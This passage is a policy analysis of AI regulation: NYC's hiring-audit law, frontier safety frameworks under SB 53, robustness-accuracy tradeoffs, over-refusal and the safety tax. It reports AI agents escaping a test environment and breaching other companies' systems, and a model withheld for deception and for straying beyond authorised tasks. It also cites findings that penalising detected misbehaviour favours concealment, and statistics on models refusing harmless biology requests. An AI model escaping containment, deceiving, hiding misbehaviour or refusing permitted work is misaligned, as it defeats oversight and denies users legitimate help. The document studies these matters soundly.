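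Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One other said it complied by not using automated tools for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere. This resembles negative defensive practice, and it may have helped or hurt applicants, depending on how fairly the firm's staff choose between candidates. No law requires employers to publish that information.

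The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law gives employers a motive to withhold unfavourable audits. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while such an audit could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case.

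An audit kept private can still help applicants, because an employer that sees a bad result may fix or replace the tool without telling anyone. No outside researcher could detect this benefit of the law, which would still have failed in its stated method of letting job seekers and the public compare employers.

Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 list of large US companies. Some employers had posted a new audit over the old one at the same web address, so only someone who had saved the old audit could compare the two.

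Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditors leave them out of their figures. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 40 people who did not give their sex. If all 40 were women, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 140, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. That is the worst case, but readers cannot rule it out from the published audit. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that the tools in their sample could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

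### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city department enforcing the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

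The department relied on complaints to find violations, but people had trouble getting complaints to it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 per cent were misrouted. Applicants also have to know that an employer used a tool before they can complain about it, and an employer that ignores the law will not have told them.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits, but it could also make employers more guarded. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which generally lets them withhold the lawyers' advice from an opponent. An employer might use that privacy to find and correct a biased tool, or only to prepare its defence.

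Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination. It has probably changed little for most applicants, because so few employers have visibly complied. The most plausible harm is false assurance, since early news reports wrongly described the law as requiring companies to prove that their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. But trained students struggled to find the audits, so few job seekers can have relied on one.

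### What people in the industry report

Companies that build AI have changed more visibly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in the industry deal with concerns such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. In the early studies, companies often tested a model for bias only because one employee pushed for it or because outsiders had complained. Studies since 2023 more often describe set procedures, dedicated staff, and checks that start while a team is still deciding what to build.

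The review cites two studies in which practitioners built high-level outside guidance, including NIST's framework, into their companies' processes. Practitioners also keep more records of user-reported failures, which could help them correct systems already in use. Some firms now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the early and late studies also had different participants, so part of the apparent progress may reflect whom researchers recruited. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But the review cannot establish from such perceptions that the people affected by AI systems are better off. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which has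 an interest in how AI ethics work is perceived.

Some evidence suggests that regulation contributed to the change. Practitioners in Europe were more aware of these issues than those elsewhere, and often said they had learned about them through the EU's data protection law. In several studies, staff used existing or expected rules to persuade managers to pay for safety and fairness work. Deng and colleagues note that this can happen before anyone enforces a rule. If so, the AI Act may already have done some good, and postponing its high-risk duties could weaken the staff's argument.

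The same studies contain plenty of evidence of box-ticking. More than 120 of the 161 mention that companies prioritize building and releasing products over this work. Staff said they had so little time that they could only test for bias superficially, and some feared the whole process was turning into a "check-the-box" exercise.

Poorly understood tests can mislead as well as waste time. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what they meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting data on people's sex, which often fails because a model can infer sex from other details. A manager who sees only that the team completed a fairness test could trust either model too much. Neither example shows that a biased system reached the public as a result.

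### Fourteen requirements at a small company

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) shows how developers judge individual legal duties. In November 2025, eight employees of a startup that makes AI for industrial training and support spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. They were three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner. None of the company's products counted as high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case that changed. The employees discussed how to meet each requirement, then charted it by its likely impact and the effort it would take.

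| Requirement | Employees' rating | Their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are dealing with AI | High impact, low effort | The product already did this |
| Keep logs of what the system does | High impact, high effort | Logs help trace errors that customers report |
| Write full technical documentation | Low impact, high effort | Its value beyond compliance was "negligible" |
| Run a formal risk management process | Low impact, high effort | It seemed rigid and mainly useful to auditors |

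The employees generally rated a duty highly if it helped users or made their own work easier, and poorly if it seemed to serve auditors and regulators. Part of the problem was that the company could not tell whether to start work on its technical documentation or wait. The Act provides for a simplified documentation form for small firms, but the form did not exist 18 months after the law was enacted.

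Logging led to a practical improvement. The company installed a tool that records each step its AI takes, and an engineer said that when a customer reported an error, the team could now trace exactly what had happened. Before, the team had relied on the customer's description, which was often incomplete. However, the developers had already wanted such a tool for finding faults, so the improvement was only partly due to the Act.

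The company also had an auditor's certification that its processes met ISO/IEC 42001. But Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that, before the workshop, AI governance existed mainly in one officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used, and the certified processes were not yet part of the developers' daily work.

This evidence comes from one small company where Jarvers was the governance officer, so colleagues may have been kinder about the exercise than they would have been to a stranger, although an outside facilitator also took notes. More importantly, the ratings record only what developers expected each duty to achieve. A document that developers find tedious may still help an auditor catch a dangerous fault, and the people this would protect did not take part in the exercise. The Nimrod safety case is a warning because its writers also treated it as paperwork.

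Still, developers who think a duty is pointless will probably perform it badly. Seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources. That supports the worry that compliance can draw effort away from real hazards, but the study did not measure whether product quality fell, and some of that quality may have been unrelated to safety.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

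Frontier developers face a different incentive, because they write the frameworks that regulators then hold them to. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, so it can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

Suppose a developer could promise either 30 days of safety testing before every release or testing "as appropriate", and expects to fall short of the 30 days one time in ten. The specific promise carries an expected fine of $100,000 per release, and the vague one almost none. A lawyer would advise the vague wording even if the engineers planned the same tests either way. The public is worse off only if the wording later affects the testing, for instance if a rival is about to release a better model and the company cuts its tests short because nothing in the framework prevents it.

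The fine is small for companies of this size. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. If the fine is too small to make companies keep their promises, as critics often say, it is also too small to explain why they would weaken them. Bad publicity and other lawsuits that cite a broken promise may matter more.

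Other pressures push companies towards stronger promises. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to supply frameworks that meet specified criteria, and business customers may prefer a developer that makes clear commitments. Public comparisons can also embarrass companies that promise less than their rivals.

The most detailed such comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. It graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Most frameworks described major decisions, including whether to pause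 development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

These grades measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. A low score means only that a framework lacks features considered good practice in older industries, and nobody has shown that those features prevent AI disasters. But the grades are a useful baseline because Stelling and colleagues found the vague language in 2025, before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and companies could be fined under it. Some commitments had also already weakened without a clear justification. Companies knew by late 2025 that the law was coming and may have adjusted their wording in advance, but vague promises are evidently common even without liability.

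Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety commitments, describes several alleged breaches. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that the company had not fully put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

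Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in a model's performance. When Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system that month, it first told the Midas Project that evaluations of an older model covered the new version. It later said it had done additional evaluations.

Each company disputes the charge or has an explanation, and Gallagher's group is not a neutral judge. The cases still show why a lawyer might fear precise language. Anyone could compare xAI's score with its limit, whereas the argument about OpenAI was over what a sentence meant. Gallagher reports no fine in any of these cases. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released its model, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

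### Anthropic's two frameworks

The best evidence that liability affects what companies promise is Anthropic's response to SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher calls the legal framework significantly thinner and says that it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. If that is right, the law can penalise Anthropic for breaking its vaguer promises but not its more demanding ones.

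Anthropic gives a more ordinary reason for the split. In a version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and will deal with other legal requirements in separate documents. It also says that much of the compliance framework grew out of what it had done for years. The split is also consistent with a wish to limit liability, but dividing promises between documents doesn't show that Anthropic did any less testing.

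When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The law may therefore have had little immediate effect on safety at those companies. Its value would lie in making it harder for them to abandon these practices and in making less careful developers adopt them.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its scaling policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. The timing is the only evidence critics of SB 53 could cite that liability under the law weakened this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and the company had already put its SB 53 obligations in a separate framework, so removing the pause from the policy would have done little to reduce the risk of a fine.

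Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous ability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

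The policy had also begun to weaken before SB 53 existed. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the March 2025 version and finds that Anthropic still promised to pause if necessary but had deleted an earlier promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to. The three are severe critics who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that building superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster. But the deletion is documented, and it came at least nine months before the law took effect.

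Karnofsky's account describes how a strict safety rule could do harm. If a test result can halt a company's main business, the people who interpret it have a strong reason to find no problem. A milder rule might produce more honest testing, but it would also remove the threat of a halt, which made the test matter. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in concluding that the milder rule was better. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

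### Testing and disclosure

Later events are a limited test of Karnofsky's argument. In August 2026, six months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic published a risk report covering how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in November and said it understated the acceleration. So removing the automatic pause did not guarantee an accurate assessment. The understatement could reflect commercial pressure, fear of liability or an honest mistake about something that was changing quickly.

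METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in a separate assessment published on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, although it based this on expectations for future models. The sequence suggests that outside reviewers with good access can correct a company's disclosures, but Anthropic did not credit METR with the decision in the filing. The public still cannot check the whole argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

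OpenAI's record of disclosing incidents is also mixed. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hochberg (2026) recounts in *Fixed or just hidden?* that OpenAI realised the agents were its own only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI then published a technical report and cooperated with an independent investigation.

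By 16 October, according to *Fortune*, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. One agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June, and *Information Age* reported that the government did not hear about it until September.

This is more openness than one would expect if legal risk simply made companies hide their failures. SB 53 may have helped, since it requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But a report to the state is different from a public account, and OpenAI had other reasons to publish once Hugging Face had disclosed the July incident. The 19 cases do not show that OpenAI's systems were becoming more dangerous, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

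A later fall in the number would be equally hard to interpret. Hochberg uses a mathematical model of how AI systems learn to argue that penalising only the misbehaviour a monitor detects can favour concealment over honest work.

### The model OpenAI held back

A safety standard had a clearer effect in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the problems included more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

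OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 because the model did badly in the company's own tests. If the tests were sound, the decision kept a less trustworthy model away from a very large number of users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so people who wanted a better model may have waited only about a month longer. The decision looks worthwhile, although outsiders cannot tell how much harm GPT-6.1 would have done or what useful work people would have done with it in the meantime.

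It is less clear why OpenAI held to its standard. The company wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and no public evidence connects the decision to SB 53 or any other law. OpenAI had spent months explaining what its agents had done wrong, and another unreliable model could have driven customers away. In a November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The slower schedule could become harmful if the requirements also delay safe models.

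OpenAI's decision shows that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a delay while its competitors keep going. But OpenAI lost one release and had a replacement ready within weeks, whereas Anthropic had promised to stop for as long as its safeguards fell short, so the decision does not show that Anthropic could have kept its old promise.

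## Does requiring robustness cost accuracy or safety?

Many AI safety frameworks call for robustness, but some ways of achieving it make a system perform worse on ordinary tasks. How much worse depends partly on how robustness is defined.

### Three meanings of robustness

Adversarial robustness concerns deliberately altered inputs, such as a scanned cheque in which a fraudster has changed a few pixels to make a bank's software misread the amount.

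Reliability under changed conditions is a system's ability to keep working when its surroundings differ from its training data for reasons other than an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, whose images may look different from those the model learned from.

Resistance to misuse is about people who try to get a working system to help them do harm, for example by persuading a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

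In Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, "robustness" means reliability. Paragraph 4, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity matter and mentions poisoned training data and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. Nolte and colleagues think that jailbreaks, which get a language model to ignore its safety limits, also fit better under cybersecurity. Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to most chatbots. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

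NIST divides the subject in much the same way. Its definition of robustness covers unanticipated uses, while attacks and misuse fall under security and resilience.

| Meaning | EU AI Act, Article 15 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity (paragraph 5) | Secure and resilient |
| Reliability under changed conditions | Robustness (paragraph 4) | Valid and reliable |
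| Resistance to misuse | Probably cybersecurity, for high-risk systems | Secure and resilient |

The Act is stricter about faults than about attacks. It requires only that protection against attacks be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", perhaps because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own system. This leaves room for judgement about adversarial robustness, the kind of robustness best documented to reduce accuracy.

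### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its errors on the training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: average of L(x, y; θ)

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst change that an attacker could make:

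minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The attacker's change is δ, and Δ is the set of changes the developer wants to guard against. For images, Δ often allows each colour value to shift by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. In each round, the training program searches for the change that most increases the model's error on each example, then adjusts the model to do better on the altered versions. This takes longer than ordinary training and often leaves the model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

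In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an example in which no training method can avoid that loss. A classifier must decide whether the answer is +1 or −1, which are equally likely. It sees one strong feature, which equals the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is the right answer multiplied by a small number, η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

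Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each one has the correct sign about 51 per cent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise from 1 to 0.01. The average is then typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is correct more than 99 per cent of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 0.06, which is twice η. The average of the weak features moves from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and a classifier that relies on it is wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack.

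No classifier can have both the higher accuracy and the resistance. Take one that is 99 per cent accurate when nobody attacks. The strong feature is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the classifier can afford to be wrong in only 1 per cent, so it has to side with the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong feature misleads. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95 per cent of cases, where the strong feature is right. The classifier will again side with the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and this time it will be wrong. It can therefore be right in at most a fifth of that 95 per cent, which is 19 per cent. The general bound is:

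accuracy under attack ≤ p ÷ (1 − p) × e

where p is how often the strong feature is right and e is the classifier's error rate without an attack. When p is 0.95, the bound is 19 times e:

| Accuracy without an attack | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

More data would not help, because the conflict is built into the example. In real experiments, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, and that the resulting models relied on features closer to the ones people use.

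### Why real images may be different

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images do not resemble this example. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any one colour value. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.21 apart on a scale of 0 to 1, while a typical attack changes each colour value by no more than 0.031.

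Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change of up to r. An altered image is still within r of its own class and at least r from any other, so a rule that picks the nearest class gets it right. In the example with weak features, random noise makes the classes overlap, so the proof does not apply. They concluded that the conflict is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

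Their proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to train one. In their tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 94 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, while the most robust methods reached between 83 and 86 per cent. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The categories in standard image collections are also unusually easy to tell apart, whereas an early tumour and a harmless shadow may look much more alike than a dog and a lorry.

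Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attributed much of the loss of accuracy to a shortage of data. They found that the loss shrank as the training set grew. To enlarge the set without labelling more images by hand, they trained an ordinary model, used it to label 500,000 unlabelled images, and then trained a robust model on the original and newly labelled images together.

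| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and also improved resistance to attack. But an ordinary model trained on the same images was 96.4 per cent accurate, so making the model robust still lowered its accuracy.

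### The accuracy gap in 2026

The gap has narrowed since then but has not closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Its fairest comparison pairs each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs. On CIFAR-10, models trained to resist a weaker attack were only 3.5 points less accurate.

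The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 63 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77 per cent for those published in 2024. The most robust of them classified 78.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 62.1 per cent under attack. The best ordinary model of any design scored 91.0 per cent on unaltered images, but some of the 12-point gap between the two comes from the ordinary model's design and training data, so the gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust.

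Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published work instead of retraining the models, and about half of the pairs of robust and ordinary models are only approximate matches. The newest robust models date from 2024, so the gap may be smaller for models trained since.

NIST's report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025) advises organisations to set priorities based on the type of system and its use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*. In his slides, Vassilev calls it "impossible" to maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness together. That fairly describes current methods, but the 2020 proof suggests that the limit may not be permanent for every task.

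A small drop in average accuracy can also hide a large drop for some groups. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) covers research in which adversarial training produced severe differences in accuracy between groups of data. A medical system's overall accuracy might therefore fall only slightly while it misses many more cases of a rare disease.

### Preparing for changed conditions

Making a model reliable under changed conditions can reduce accuracy much less. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained models to handle images that were rotated or off-centre, as often happens without an attacker. Accuracy on the original images went from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent, while accuracy on the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2 to 73.9 per cent.

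One experiment on small photographs cannot establish that hospital scans would give the same result. But training on plausible variations prepares a model for inputs it may receive in use, which is a reason to expect a smaller loss of accuracy. Article 15 also allows backup and fail-safe plans, which need not change the model. For instance, a hospital could send any image that differs too much from the software's training data straight to a radiologist. That would take some of the radiologist's time but would not make the software less accurate.

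Showing that a model resists adversarial attacks is a poor substitute for showing this kind of reliability. Bunzel cautions that a model's score against a standard attack may not predict how well it performs on corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. A firm could give up several points of accuracy to resist attacks and still have a system that fails when the hospital replaces its X-ray machine.

A compliance check may not reveal that a provider tested for the wrong conditions. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes after testing only for blurred images, even if its customers' problems come from new equipment.

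### Refusing harmless requests

To make language models resist misuse, developers train them to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block some requests before the model answers. Both can also stop harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Over-refusal may be a form of negative defensive practice, like a surgeon turning away high-risk patients. A company could face a lawsuit or scandal over a dangerous answer, but someone who fails to get useful help can seldom sue.

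Over-refusal appears to be uncommon in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam and two open-weight models each refused between 2.3 and 4.3 per cent of 100,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The collection leaves out toxic prompts, but some of the rest may still have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals is probably lower.

Biologists can face many more refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts, nearly all about designing or analysing proteins. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task with different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Refusal rates across all the prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. According to the online leaderboard of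 Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company that built the test, GPT-5.5 refused 58 per cent of the harmless versions and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 per cent, while several models refused none.

A model that never refuses is not necessarily better. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and scored each model as follows:

score = share of those prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

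A perfect score is 1. Mistral Large 3 refused no harmless prompts but scored only 0.01, because it refused almost no other prompts either. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.23, 65 per cent lower than earlier versions, and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests. Its additional refusals of harmless prompts therefore seem to have added no safety that the test could measure. The test did not measure whether any of the answers would have helped someone make a weapon.

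Filters cause a large share of over-refusal in some systems. In a test of Claude Opus 5 on difficult prompts for measuring over-refusal, reported in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent, so nearly three-quarters of the refusals came from the filter. A company can usually adjust a filter faster than retrain a model. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the safeguards on its Fable 5 model too strict and said it was working to reduce mistaken blocks on biological research, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

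Competition also limits the damage. Weidener and colleagues note that developers openly compete to reduce over-refusal, and their results suggest that when one model refuses a biologist's question, another will often answer it. A law that made every developer equally cautious would remove that option. It would also make it harder for someone with bad intentions to switch to a more permissive model, which is the main argument for such a law.

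### Reasoning lost to safety training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it worse at unrelated tasks, a loss that researchers call the "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for models that reason step by step:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, using mathematics and science questions. They tried two sets of 1,000 safety examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed passage of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning followed by an answer.

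| s1.1-32B | Average reasoning score | Harmful questions given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal training nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than its base model, which had scored 40.8 per cent before any reasoning training. Another model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on a science test after SafeChain training and still gave harmful answers about as often as before. A third model lost only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect this was because the SafeChain examples came from a model closely related to the third one and resembled its way of reasoning.

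Later work supports that explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that rewrites safety examples to resemble the model's own output. With the DirectRefusal examples, the method improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 per cent compared with ordinary safety training and kept the model just as safe. The model lost more reasoning ability the more the examples differed from what it would normally write.

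*SAVeR²* proposes first teaching the model to reason about safety, then selecting examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewarding answers that a program can check. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier methods had reduced the loss to a slight one.

Much of the safety tax therefore seems to come from crude training, and better training can avoid it. The 2025 experiments used fairly small models and a simple procedure, so their figures may not hold for the leading commercial models. Outsiders can rarely measure the safety tax in those models because companies seldom release versions from before safety training.

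The choice of test could still matter a great deal. A framework that required only a low rate of harmful answers would rank DirectRefusal far above SafeChain, even though DirectRefusal halved the model's reasoning score. Reporting the reasoning score beside the safety score, as a balancing measure, would show the developer this loss.

### When the demand is worth its cost

Whether adversarial training reduces errors overall depends on how often attacks happen. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. The training helps if:

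q × accuracy gained under attack > (1 − q) × accuracy lost on unaltered inputs

In the CIFAR-10 results with extra images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 57.7 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.4 points. It therefore reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 5.6 per cent of inputs. Without the extra images, the threshold is 15 per cent, so better training methods make requiring robustness worthwhile in more settings. If an error caused by an attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold with extra images would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

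Few systems face attacks on as many as one input in 18. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will seldom see a street sign that somebody has tampered with. But past attack rates can be misleading, because criminals will attack a system more often once they discover that attacks work. Software that detects forged documents or fraudulent payments needs adversarial robustness even if attacks are rare at first, because its opponents have a strong motive and can keep trying.

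Software that reads a hospital's scans gets its images straight from the hospital's own machines, so anyone able to alter them would probably have broken into the hospital's network already. Better network security would stop that person without making the software less accurate. Adversarial training would protect patients from this unlikely attack but cause more wrong readings every day, so requiring it would do harm if the lost accuracy outweighed the protection. The hospital still has good reason to require that the software stay reliable when conditions change, because it will certainly replace its machines one day.

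Resistance to misuse requires a similar judgement, but the possible harm can be much larger. If a public chatbot could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, preventing even a small chance of that might justify many mistaken refusals. It does not justify refusing requests that pose no such danger, and the best-scoring models show that some developers could distinguish dangerous requests from others more accurately than they do now.

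Article 15 lets providers make these distinctions, since it requires measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate". The technical standards could remove that flexibility. If they set one adversarial test for all high-risk systems, most providers would probably train their models to pass it to gain the presumption of conformity, even if an attack was unlikely. If the standards instead required providers to consider first who could alter a system's inputs and what they would gain by it, the hospital could focus on the new X-ray machine.

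## Does requiring explainability cost accuracy or safety?

Many frameworks ask for explainability. A developer can provide it by building a model simple enough for people to read, or by building an opaque model and generating explanations of its outputs afterwards. A readable model may make more mistakes than an opaque one. Explanations generated afterwards don't change the model's accuracy, but they can be wrong and can lead people to accept a bad answer.

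### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of a model whose predictions a defendant could check by hand. The model predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

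A model may be opaque because it involves too many calculations for anyone to follow, or because its owner keeps it secret. Image classifiers are commonly explained with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so they show which parts of the picture mattered but not how the model used them.

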